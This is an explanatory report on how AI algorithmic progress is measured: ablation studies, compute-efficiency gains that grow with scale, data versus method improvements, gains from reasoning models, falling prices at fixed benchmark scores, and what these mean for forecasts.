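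As Whitfill says, the surest way to settle it is to run experiments in which the researchers choose the compute and the method themselves. The gains measured in the small training runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* depend on scale, which raises a further doubt. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubles about every seven months if compute grows as it did historically, and about every 13 months if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

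## Finding which changes produced the gains

A yearly rate fitted to many models doesn't show which changes produced it. Researchers can find out by running ablations, in which they replace one improvement in a modern training method with its older equivalent, train the model again, and measure how much compute it needs to reach the same loss. The improvement's compute-efficiency gain is the ratio of that compute to the amount the modern method needs.

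### One change at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They set a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered model could reach. They tried several learning rates for each model, since a model with an older component may need a different rate to perform best.

Most of the changes they tested concern details of the network. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside it to keep training stable. A position encoding gives each token's position in the text, and an activation function is the non-linear step inside each layer.

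| Change | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The optimiser AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encodings | 1.44× |
| The activation function SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
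| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05× |

Some of these gains depend on the rest of the setup. SGD came this close to AdamW only when the model processed 64 passages before each adjustment, and it did very badly with more than 128. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers proposing a method tend to report a larger gain for it than later papers that only include it in a comparison.

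These gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, multiply to 21.7×, but the changes together gave only 7.9×. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the changes at once, the combined gain was 1.33×, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55×. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

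The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, but comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×. So the four changes may overlap much less than the fitted curves suggest. For the whole set of changes, however, individual runs give 5.9×, which is even further below 21.7×.

Gundlach and colleagues then took estimates from other papers for improvements they couldn't easily test: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9× gives 76×. Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000×, 290 times as large.

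A loss of 5.3 is also very poor. A model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200, and a change that hardly helps such a model might help a good one much more.

### Gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, with the learning rate tuned separately for each architecture. They fitted each family's loss to a power law with a floor of 1.9:

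| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Early transformer, with four changes reverted | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly parallel curves, so the changes between them give about the same gain at every scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter. Ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's loss above the floor and 19% of a modern transformer's, so the transformer's advantage grows as both get more compute.

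The exponents determine how fast it grows. Suppose the old method follows a power law with exponent a and the new one with exponent b:

L − L∞ = A / C_old^a

L − L∞ = B / C_new^b

At equal loss the right-hand sides are equal, which gives the compute the new method needs:

C_new = (B/A)^(1/b) × C_old^(a/b)

The compute-efficiency gain is C_old / C_new, or

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent 1 − a/b is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.067 for the LSTM and b = 0.093 for the modern transformer, the exponent is 0.28.

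That exponent applies to the old method's compute. A developer scaling up transformers needs to know how the gain grows with the transformer's compute, and solving the same equations for C_new gives an exponent of b/a − 1, or 0.39. The second exponent is larger because when a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's compute must grow more than tenfold to match its performance.

Ho's newsletter gives gains of 6.3× and 26×, taken from an earlier version of the paper, and these imply a similar exponent. Compute grows 30-fold between the two points and the gain grows about fourfold, so the exponent is log(26/6.3) / log 30, or 0.42.

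If compute grows 4.1× a year, the gain over LSTMs grows by 4.1^0.42, or 1.8×, a year with an exponent of 0.42, and by 1.7× with an exponent of 0.39. An analyst who compares each year's models with LSTMs would record this growth as software progress, even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer.

### Progress compared with what?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes a company that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then trains larger and larger ones without changing its method. He supposes that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes ten times larger by 2025. The company's software would then have improved tenfold in seven years, or 1.4× a year, compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with its own 2018 transformer.

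Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with their own estimates. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last, the gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, a yearly rate of zero. Both rates are correct, but the one measured against LSTMs doesn't imply that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

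Byrnes thinks this effect accounts for much of Ho and colleagues' 3× a year. One commenter on his essay was less sure, because Ho and colleagues' data include many transformers trained with similar compute in different years. If the later ones were no better, the fit should have shown no progress among them. That is right in principle, but compute and date rise together in these data, and the preferred equation uses the same exponents for every method, so a steeper curve could easily appear as an improvement over time. How much of the 3× arises this way remains unclear.

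### Balancing model size and data

The other change that matters more at larger scale is the correction of Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla results put the best exponents at about 0.45 and 0.55, so the two should grow at similar rates.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They took the loss formula from the Chinchilla paper, with N parameters and D tokens,

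L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

and worked out the loss for a developer who follows Kaplan and colleagues' rule exactly. Then they calculated how much compute would reach the same loss with the best division. The answer is 1.2× less at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7× less at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Developers didn't always follow the rule strictly. For GPT-3's compute, it prescribes a model of about 510 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and the calculated gain from rebalancing is 11×. OpenAI actually used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. From that starting point, the same formula gives a gain of only 3×, so 11× is an overestimate for GPT-3.

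### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, and combined the gains since 2012:

| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' balance | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
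| All changes together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. The total reconstructed gain equals 2.1× a year over 11 years, which is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

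The main weakness is that the 352× depends on extrapolating a curve across five orders of magnitude, because all their LSTMs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP. To test how much this matters, they changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranges from 485× to 35,860×.

The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930×, about twice the latest figure. Scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the total in both versions, so their share is much better established than the total itself, at least if the exponents are roughly right.

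The comparison with transformers may be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to tune and scale transformers well, and few did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at each size could have made the LSTM's curve steeper. They did try LSTMs with two layers instead of one, and those did worse at every size.

On the other hand, they may have underestimated how much of the progress depends on scale. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain over ordinary transformers grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These studies disagree on the size of the gain, since the larger figure was measured at lower compute.

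If most of the gain depends on scale, algorithms have helped small developers much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress totals only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. Researchers could also overlook an important method in small experiments, because its gain may be modest without far more compute.

Scale dependence can't explain every recent improvement. Ho points out that models became more capable over the year before his newsletter, though training compute didn't grow much. An advantage that grows with compute would also have grown little. He thinks better data is the more likely cause, but adds that better data could also make the curve steeper.

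### A contest to train a small model

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, entrants train a language model as quickly as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Every record comes with its code and training log, so outsiders can see exactly what changed, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

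In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used the records to estimate progress at a fixed scale with fixed data. The compute needed to reach the target fell about 30-fold, which he converted to a gain of 1.6× a year. He had the language model Claude sort the records by their main innovation and checked a sample himself. Architectural changes contributed most.

Gundlach's yearly rate depends on the starting date. The contest's entrants achieved the 30-fold reduction in about two years, or more than 5× a year. Gundlach spreads it over seven years because the contest's baseline imitates a model from 2019. That seems more sensible, since entrants could use many improvements that other researchers had published since 2019. But some of the entrants' ideas were new, and by concentrating their effort they probably found those faster than the seven-year average rate.

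The speedrun's 1.6× a year is close to the 1.58× that Gundlach derives from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. He finds the match suspiciously good. The 1.58× covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers, whereas the speedrun's baseline was already a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years both estimates cover, the paper's results imply a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average rate gives 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun gains won't carry over to larger models and that his earlier experiments missed some innovations.

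Contests like the speedrun reward tricks that suit one particular target. Keller Jordan, who founded it, expects some of the winning methods not to work at larger scales, and the gains were slightly greater for smaller models. Unlike the transformer, none of the changes seems to become much more valuable with scale. The speedrun is therefore good evidence of how much many small improvements can achieve together, but it can't capture the scale-dependent gains that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

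The contest also allows a comparison that is rarely possible, between savings in time and savings in FLOP. Entrants win by cutting time, which they can do by making better use of the chips or by needing fewer operations. Gundlach attributes only a factor of about 1.1 to better use of the chips and the rest to fewer operations. The baseline already included FlashAttention and other engineering improvements, which left less to gain from using the chips better.

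### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, later released nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold fall over seven years might divide:

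| Cause | Total factor | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| All causes together | 600× | 2.5× |

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they account for a 40× reduction, or 1.7× a year, well below the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. Byrnes meant the breakdown to check that his general account could produce the right total. He took the hardware factor from Epoch AI's estimate of price trends but chose the other three to fit that total, so different values with the same product would fit just as well.

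Gundlach did a similar calculation for Karpathy's earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. He attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and 3 to needing fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2× for better use of the chips. That is close to Byrnes's 2.5×, but the agreement depends on the speed Gundlach assumes for the H100. He uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. At the ordinary speed, hardware would account for only 5.5×, leaving about 4× for better use of the chips.

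Chip utilisation alone probably can't explain a factor of four. In figures that a commenter on Byrnes's essay collected from published training runs, utilisation rose from 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019 to between 38% and 55% for several large runs in 2024. That is less than a twofold improvement, though the later runs also had to coordinate far more chips. The rest of the gap could come from lower-precision arithmetic or from errors in the estimate of GPT-2's compute, which Gundlach says could be off by a factor of three either way.

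### The case for better data

Better data is the largest item in Byrnes's breakdown. Beren Millidge (2025) goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that few changes to architectures or optimisers have had a large effect in recent years. He says he is relying on his experience in the field, and he offers no detailed measurements.

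Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models with Meta's Llama 2. He says their architectures and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child who takes it with no preparation.

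The example doesn't hold compute constant. Qwen3-8B took about twice as much training compute as the largest Llama 2 model, despite having less than an eighth of the parameters. Some of its advantage over Llama 2 models of its own size therefore comes from longer training. Still, a result from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supports the general point. They erased the newer models' lead on MMLU with practice questions alone.

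Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which he thinks came mostly from large AI developers. Specialists write questions, answers and reasoning for these companies, and programmers build copies of websites for training models to carry out tasks. The spending shows that developers expect better data to help, but not how much compute the data saves.

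Gundlach partly disagrees. Karpathy's replications matched GPT-2's scores on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, with fewer tokens by training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The largest GPT-2 had processed an estimated 100 billion tokens, and Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion. For the smallest version he needed fewer than 10 billion, a saving of about 10×. Including a saving that large would raise the speedrun's gain from 30× to 300×, or about 2.2× a year.

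But OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a model learns less from its tenth pass over a passage than from a new one. With more text of the same quality and a better balance between model size and data, OpenAI could have avoided using much of that compute. Gundlach estimates that better data quality alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4, and concludes that how developers use data matters more than the data itself. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

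### Old and new methods on old and new data

Millidge had proposed settling the question by training old and new methods on old and new data, all with the same compute, to see which change helps more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran almost this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one published training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The methods ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models using combinations of method and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

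At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget tested, six years of better data gave a 12× gain and six years of better methods gave a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress.

Their result also answers part of Gundlach's objection. They searched for the best balance between model size and amount of text for each combination, so a poor balance can't explain the advantage of the newer datasets. Repetition probably can't explain it either, because at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP requires about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText contains about 9 billion.

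The two gains don't multiply here either. Their product is 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. They describe the effects of methods and data as mostly independent because adding the two effects predicts 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that doesn't imply that the compute savings multiply. A developer who already had the 2025 data apparently gained little by also adopting the 2025 methods, at least at this scale.

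Experiments on small models may overstate the benefit of filtering. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer may have to train on it more than once. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, the 12× would be smaller at the frontier.

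The methods may also have contributed more than 3.7×. Much of the work on architectures made it possible to train very large models without training breaking down or running out of memory. Patel and Han couldn't observe that benefit because their models were small enough to train without such help. The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on Patel and Han's benchmarks than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but they might have done better on questions about law or programming.

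### Loss, teachers and the limits of the data

Better data is a poor explanation for Ho and colleagues' rate of 3× a year, because they measured loss on fixed collections of text. Training on educational web pages can help a model answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress [Linkpost]*, a forum discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* stresses that the gains in that paper are also in loss, not in performance on tasks. The co-author adds that the paper doesn't claim data must account for the part of the 22,000× that its reconstruction leaves out. Scale-dependent methods could therefore explain most of the progress in loss while data explains most of the progress on benchmarks.

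Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, because they can save a small model so much compute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that distillation should give a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it. After that, small models would improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling. If a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, it can also produce a smaller student that is as good as the old one. He thinks this is the main reason the price of running a model at a given level of performance keeps dropping.

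Distillation can't fully explain the fast progress in training efficiency, though. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very high rates of progress, and he isn't convinced that either account fits the numbers.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to label an improvement as data or algorithms. Synthetic text comes from a procedure that someone designed, and FineWeb-Edu was made by filtering the web with a program. Anyone measuring software progress as a whole can count such improvements without classifying them. The distinction matters more for how long the gains can last. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by choosing from it. Their experiment didn't test whether synthetic data can extend that stock without making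 models worse.

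## Measuring gains from post-training and longer reasoning

Ho and colleagues' rate of 3× a year covers only pre-training, but developers now make many of their improvements afterwards. Teaching a pre-trained model to use a calculator or to reason at length before it answers may hardly change its loss on Wikipedia text. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures. They attributed the speed-up to reasoning models, so a rate based on pre-training alone would miss it.

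### Converting a method into training compute

In 2023, when most forecasting work covered only pre-training, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to compare post-training methods on a common scale. For each method, they estimated how much extra pre-training would have raised a test score by the same amount. They ran no experiments, so they often searched published results for a small model with the method that beat a larger model without it.

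Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. If the two models were otherwise equally good for their compute, the gain from using tools was more than 20×. That assumption is doubtful because different companies built the models and trained them on different text.

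| Method | Compute-efficiency gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5× on science, over 67× on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
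| Training on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most gains from single methods were between 5× and 30×, and that the extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. But each gain applies to a particular test: learning to use a calculator helps a model only with arithmetic, while more pre-training improves it at almost everything.

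Multiplying the gains in this list doesn't give a yearly rate, because Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much the methods overlap or how their gains change with scale, and researchers seldom publish methods that failed. Some of the gains also require spending more to run the model. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds little to the cost of training but makes each answer cost the user 200 times as much.

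### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. Then they found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute, because they assumed OpenAI had turned GPT-4o into o1.

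On GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's hard science questions, the gain was about 9×. The same calculation was repeated for the hardest level of MATH and for a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, gave results from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The OpenAI results were broadly similar.

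OpenAI probably used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than GPT-4o, a small increase for the improvement it brought, but o1 also uses more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets researchers separate the effects of training and longer thinking, because its extended thinking can be switched off. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally, or roughly 3× each for a total gain of 10×. The separation isn't perfect, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older Claude model. Switching extended thinking on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20.

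The 10× estimate could be too low, because OpenAI's larger GPT models also had better pre-training software, which makes the fitted curve too steep. It could also be too high if Anthropic improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet in other ways, because the comparison would count those improvements as gains from reasoning.

### Why MMLU hardly moved

OpenAI reported MMLU scores of 88.7% for GPT-4o and 91.8% for o1, a rise of 3.1 points. Based on the line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the logit scale, this rise is roughly equivalent to a 1.8× increase in compute if the exam's ceiling is 100%, or 2.8× if it is 95%. GPT-4o's score already includes part of the benefit of reasoning, because the model reasoned before answering. Measured from GPT-4o's five-shot score of 87.2%, the gain is 2.3× or 3.9×, respectively. All four estimates are well below 10×.

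With a ceiling of 95%, GPT-4o could have gained at most about six points on MMLU. Two earlier versions of GPT-4o scored around 49% on GPQA Diamond and the hardest MATH problems in Epoch AI's tests, so about half the marks were still available.

The logit calculation already allows for the lack of room for improvement, so the kind of question probably matters too. By reasoning for longer, a model can solve an algebra problem in steps and check the result, but it can't work out a fact it never learned, such as the embryological origin of the hyoid bone. MMLU contains both kinds of question, but many depend mainly on knowledge. It is also easiest for developers to train a model to reason on problems with checkable answers.

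About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning models did little better at GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location, or at a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that tasks with images or hard-to-check answers benefit less, but they note that reasoning models did do better on another image test and on a test with open-ended answers.

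### Compute spent on the answer

A developer can use more compute in training so that each answer takes less, for example by training a smaller model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP for each answer. Suppose also that with ten times the training compute, the developer can get an equally good model that needs only 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer. The extra training uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each answer saves 9 × 10¹⁴, so the savings match the extra training compute after 100 billion answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day reaches that point in 100 days. If the same saving per answer takes 100 times the training compute, the service needs about three years.

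A developer can also make the opposite trade, spending less on training and letting the model think for longer. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a model that had only the original report of a programming bug fixed it 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% of the time at high effort. This was the most favourable case for longer thinking. On most of the five tasks, the model nearly always succeeded at any effort. A more structured description of the same bug also raised its success rate to 99.6%.

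*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents didn't succeed more often when they used more tokens. That fits with the first result, because an agent that is stuck also uses many tokens.

A table of scores doesn't show differences in cost, which can be large. For the data-analysis tasks in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, over 150 times as much as with the Chinese model GLM, which cost at most $0.055.

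Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, raises this problem about METR's task lengths. Over the seven years METR's data covers, the number of parameters in models grew 4,000-fold, and models generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. He argues that forecasters can't judge the trend without knowing what the work cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether the trend depends on high spending by counting only tasks that a model completed for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. With limits from 1/4 down to 1/32, the task length doubled at a similar pace. So rising costs don't seem to explain the growth in task length, though they can still distort a comparison between two models.

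### Prices at a fixed score

The price of reaching a given score is a second measure of efficiency, and it includes the cost of longer reasoning if one counts the reasoning tokens. In the best-known example, from Stanford's AI Index as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, a million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Silicon Canals reports that the level was GPT-3.5's MMLU score and that the cheaper model was Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B. The price fell more than 280-fold in 23 months, or about 19× a year.

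At a higher MMLU score of 83%, the price fell 62-fold between March 2023 and late 2024, according to *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), a post by Guido Appenzeller for the investment firm a16z. Appenzeller warns that developers may have trained some of the cheaper models on the exam.

Such a fall combines better software with cheaper chips, lower profit margins and longer training of small models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and attributed the cut to greater efficiency. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says that better low-level code had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%. That saving alone would lower the price by a factor of 1.25, but Luna's price fell by a factor of 5. OpenAI may have made other savings, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6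 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models.

### Removing chips and competition

*The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the contribution of software. Gundlach and colleagues recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied the prices by the tokens each model had used on a benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

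Here t is time in years, and β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a fixed score. The analysis included only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. The price fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7× on the mock AIME and 4.7× on SWE-bench Verified. The last figure has a 90% interval from 0.7× to 32×, so it is consistent with no fall.

To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open models only. Any company can run an open model, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. Prices for these models fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. They assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so they divided these rates by 1.43. This left about 3.2× and 3.3× a year, which they attribute to software.

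The title of their hardware source, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, implies a factor of 1.3 rather than 1.43. The choice makes little difference. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5× on GPQA Diamond, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 gives 3.1×.

The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model instead of only those that advanced the frontier, the software gain on GPQA Diamond fell to 0.85× a year, which is a slight yearly loss, with an interval from 0.4× to 1.7×. They argue that many of the other models were designed for different goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× rate applies to someone who always switches to the best-value model.

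The figure nearly matches Ho and colleagues' 3× for pre-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as agreement between the two kinds of measurement, but Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is sceptical. The match is weak evidence of agreement, because Ho and colleagues' rate is for the operations needed for training, while the other is for the cost of answering.

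### Why the best scores cost more

The price of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the record-setting model on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. For example, if a unit of work becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as many units, the record costs ten times more.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. Among the models that advanced the frontier of price and score, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when they held price constant. On AIME, holding price constant lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. When they separately fit the seven models with record scores on GPQA Diamond, they found no effect of price, so the estimate of one half is uncertain.

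### What a completed task costs

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree sharply about prices. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, counting all the tokens a model used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports their main result, that this price has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13× a year.

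In their most striking example, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at 81.25% accuracy fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from $0.30 with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The example probably uses Luna's price after the cut, because $0.0004 buys about 330 tokens of output at that price but would have bought fewer than 70 before. If so, the cut alone accounts for a factor of five of the 725-fold drop.

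Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates equal about 75× and 5× a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge extra for a new capability until rivals catch up. If so, the fastest falls reflect shrinking profits as well as better software.

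*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level. Using a regression, it estimated that the price per token for models of equal capability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Sellers hardly changed the prices of models already on sale. The decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

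A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, so Zhu also estimated the price per completed task. He calculated it three ways and got yearly changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 in the logarithm of the price, with every interval including zero. He withdrew an earlier result for completed tasks that he had reported in the first version of his paper.

This doesn't show that completed tasks stopped getting cheaper. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices, so he couldn't test their estimate of 13× a year. That estimate suits a buyer who switches models constantly for tasks like those in the tests. There is no reliable figure for the average buyer.

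### The missing compute figures

Prices can't make up for the lack of public figures on post-training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that there is little public data on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3.

The gap matters little for o1. If its reasoning training added 20% to GPT-4o's compute, an apparent 10× gain becomes 8.3× after counting that compute. But developers have since scaled up reasoning training. If a newer model used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the same apparent gain would be only 5×, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

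## Using the estimates in forecasts

To project AI capabilities a few years ahead, a forecaster picks a growth rate for training compute and a rate of software progress, multiplies them to get the growth in effective compute, and converts that growth into a test score or another measure of ability. This method assumes that the two rates are independent. If some software gains appear only because developers keep adding compute, anything that slows the growth of compute will also slow software progress.

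### One slowdown, two forecasts

Suppose training compute, which has been growing 5× a year, grows only 2× a year from now on. If software improves 3× a year regardless, growth in effective compute falls from 15× to 6× a year.

Now suppose instead that nobody invents anything new, and all software progress comes from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The compute-efficiency gain is then proportional to C^0.42, where C is training compute and 0.42 is the exponent from the early comparison of transformers with LSTMs. Effective compute is proportional to

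C × C^0.42 = C^1.42

This gives growth of 5^1.42, or 9.8×, a year before the slowdown and 2^1.42, or 2.7×, a year after it. Software's contribution drops from 2.0× to 1.3× a year, even though researchers are no less productive.

| Source of software progress | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Three years at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute, 3× a year | 15× | 6× | 216× |
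| Entirely scale-dependent | 9.8× | 2.7× | 19× |

After three years of slower compute growth, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 11. Without the slowdown, they would differ by less than a factor of four.

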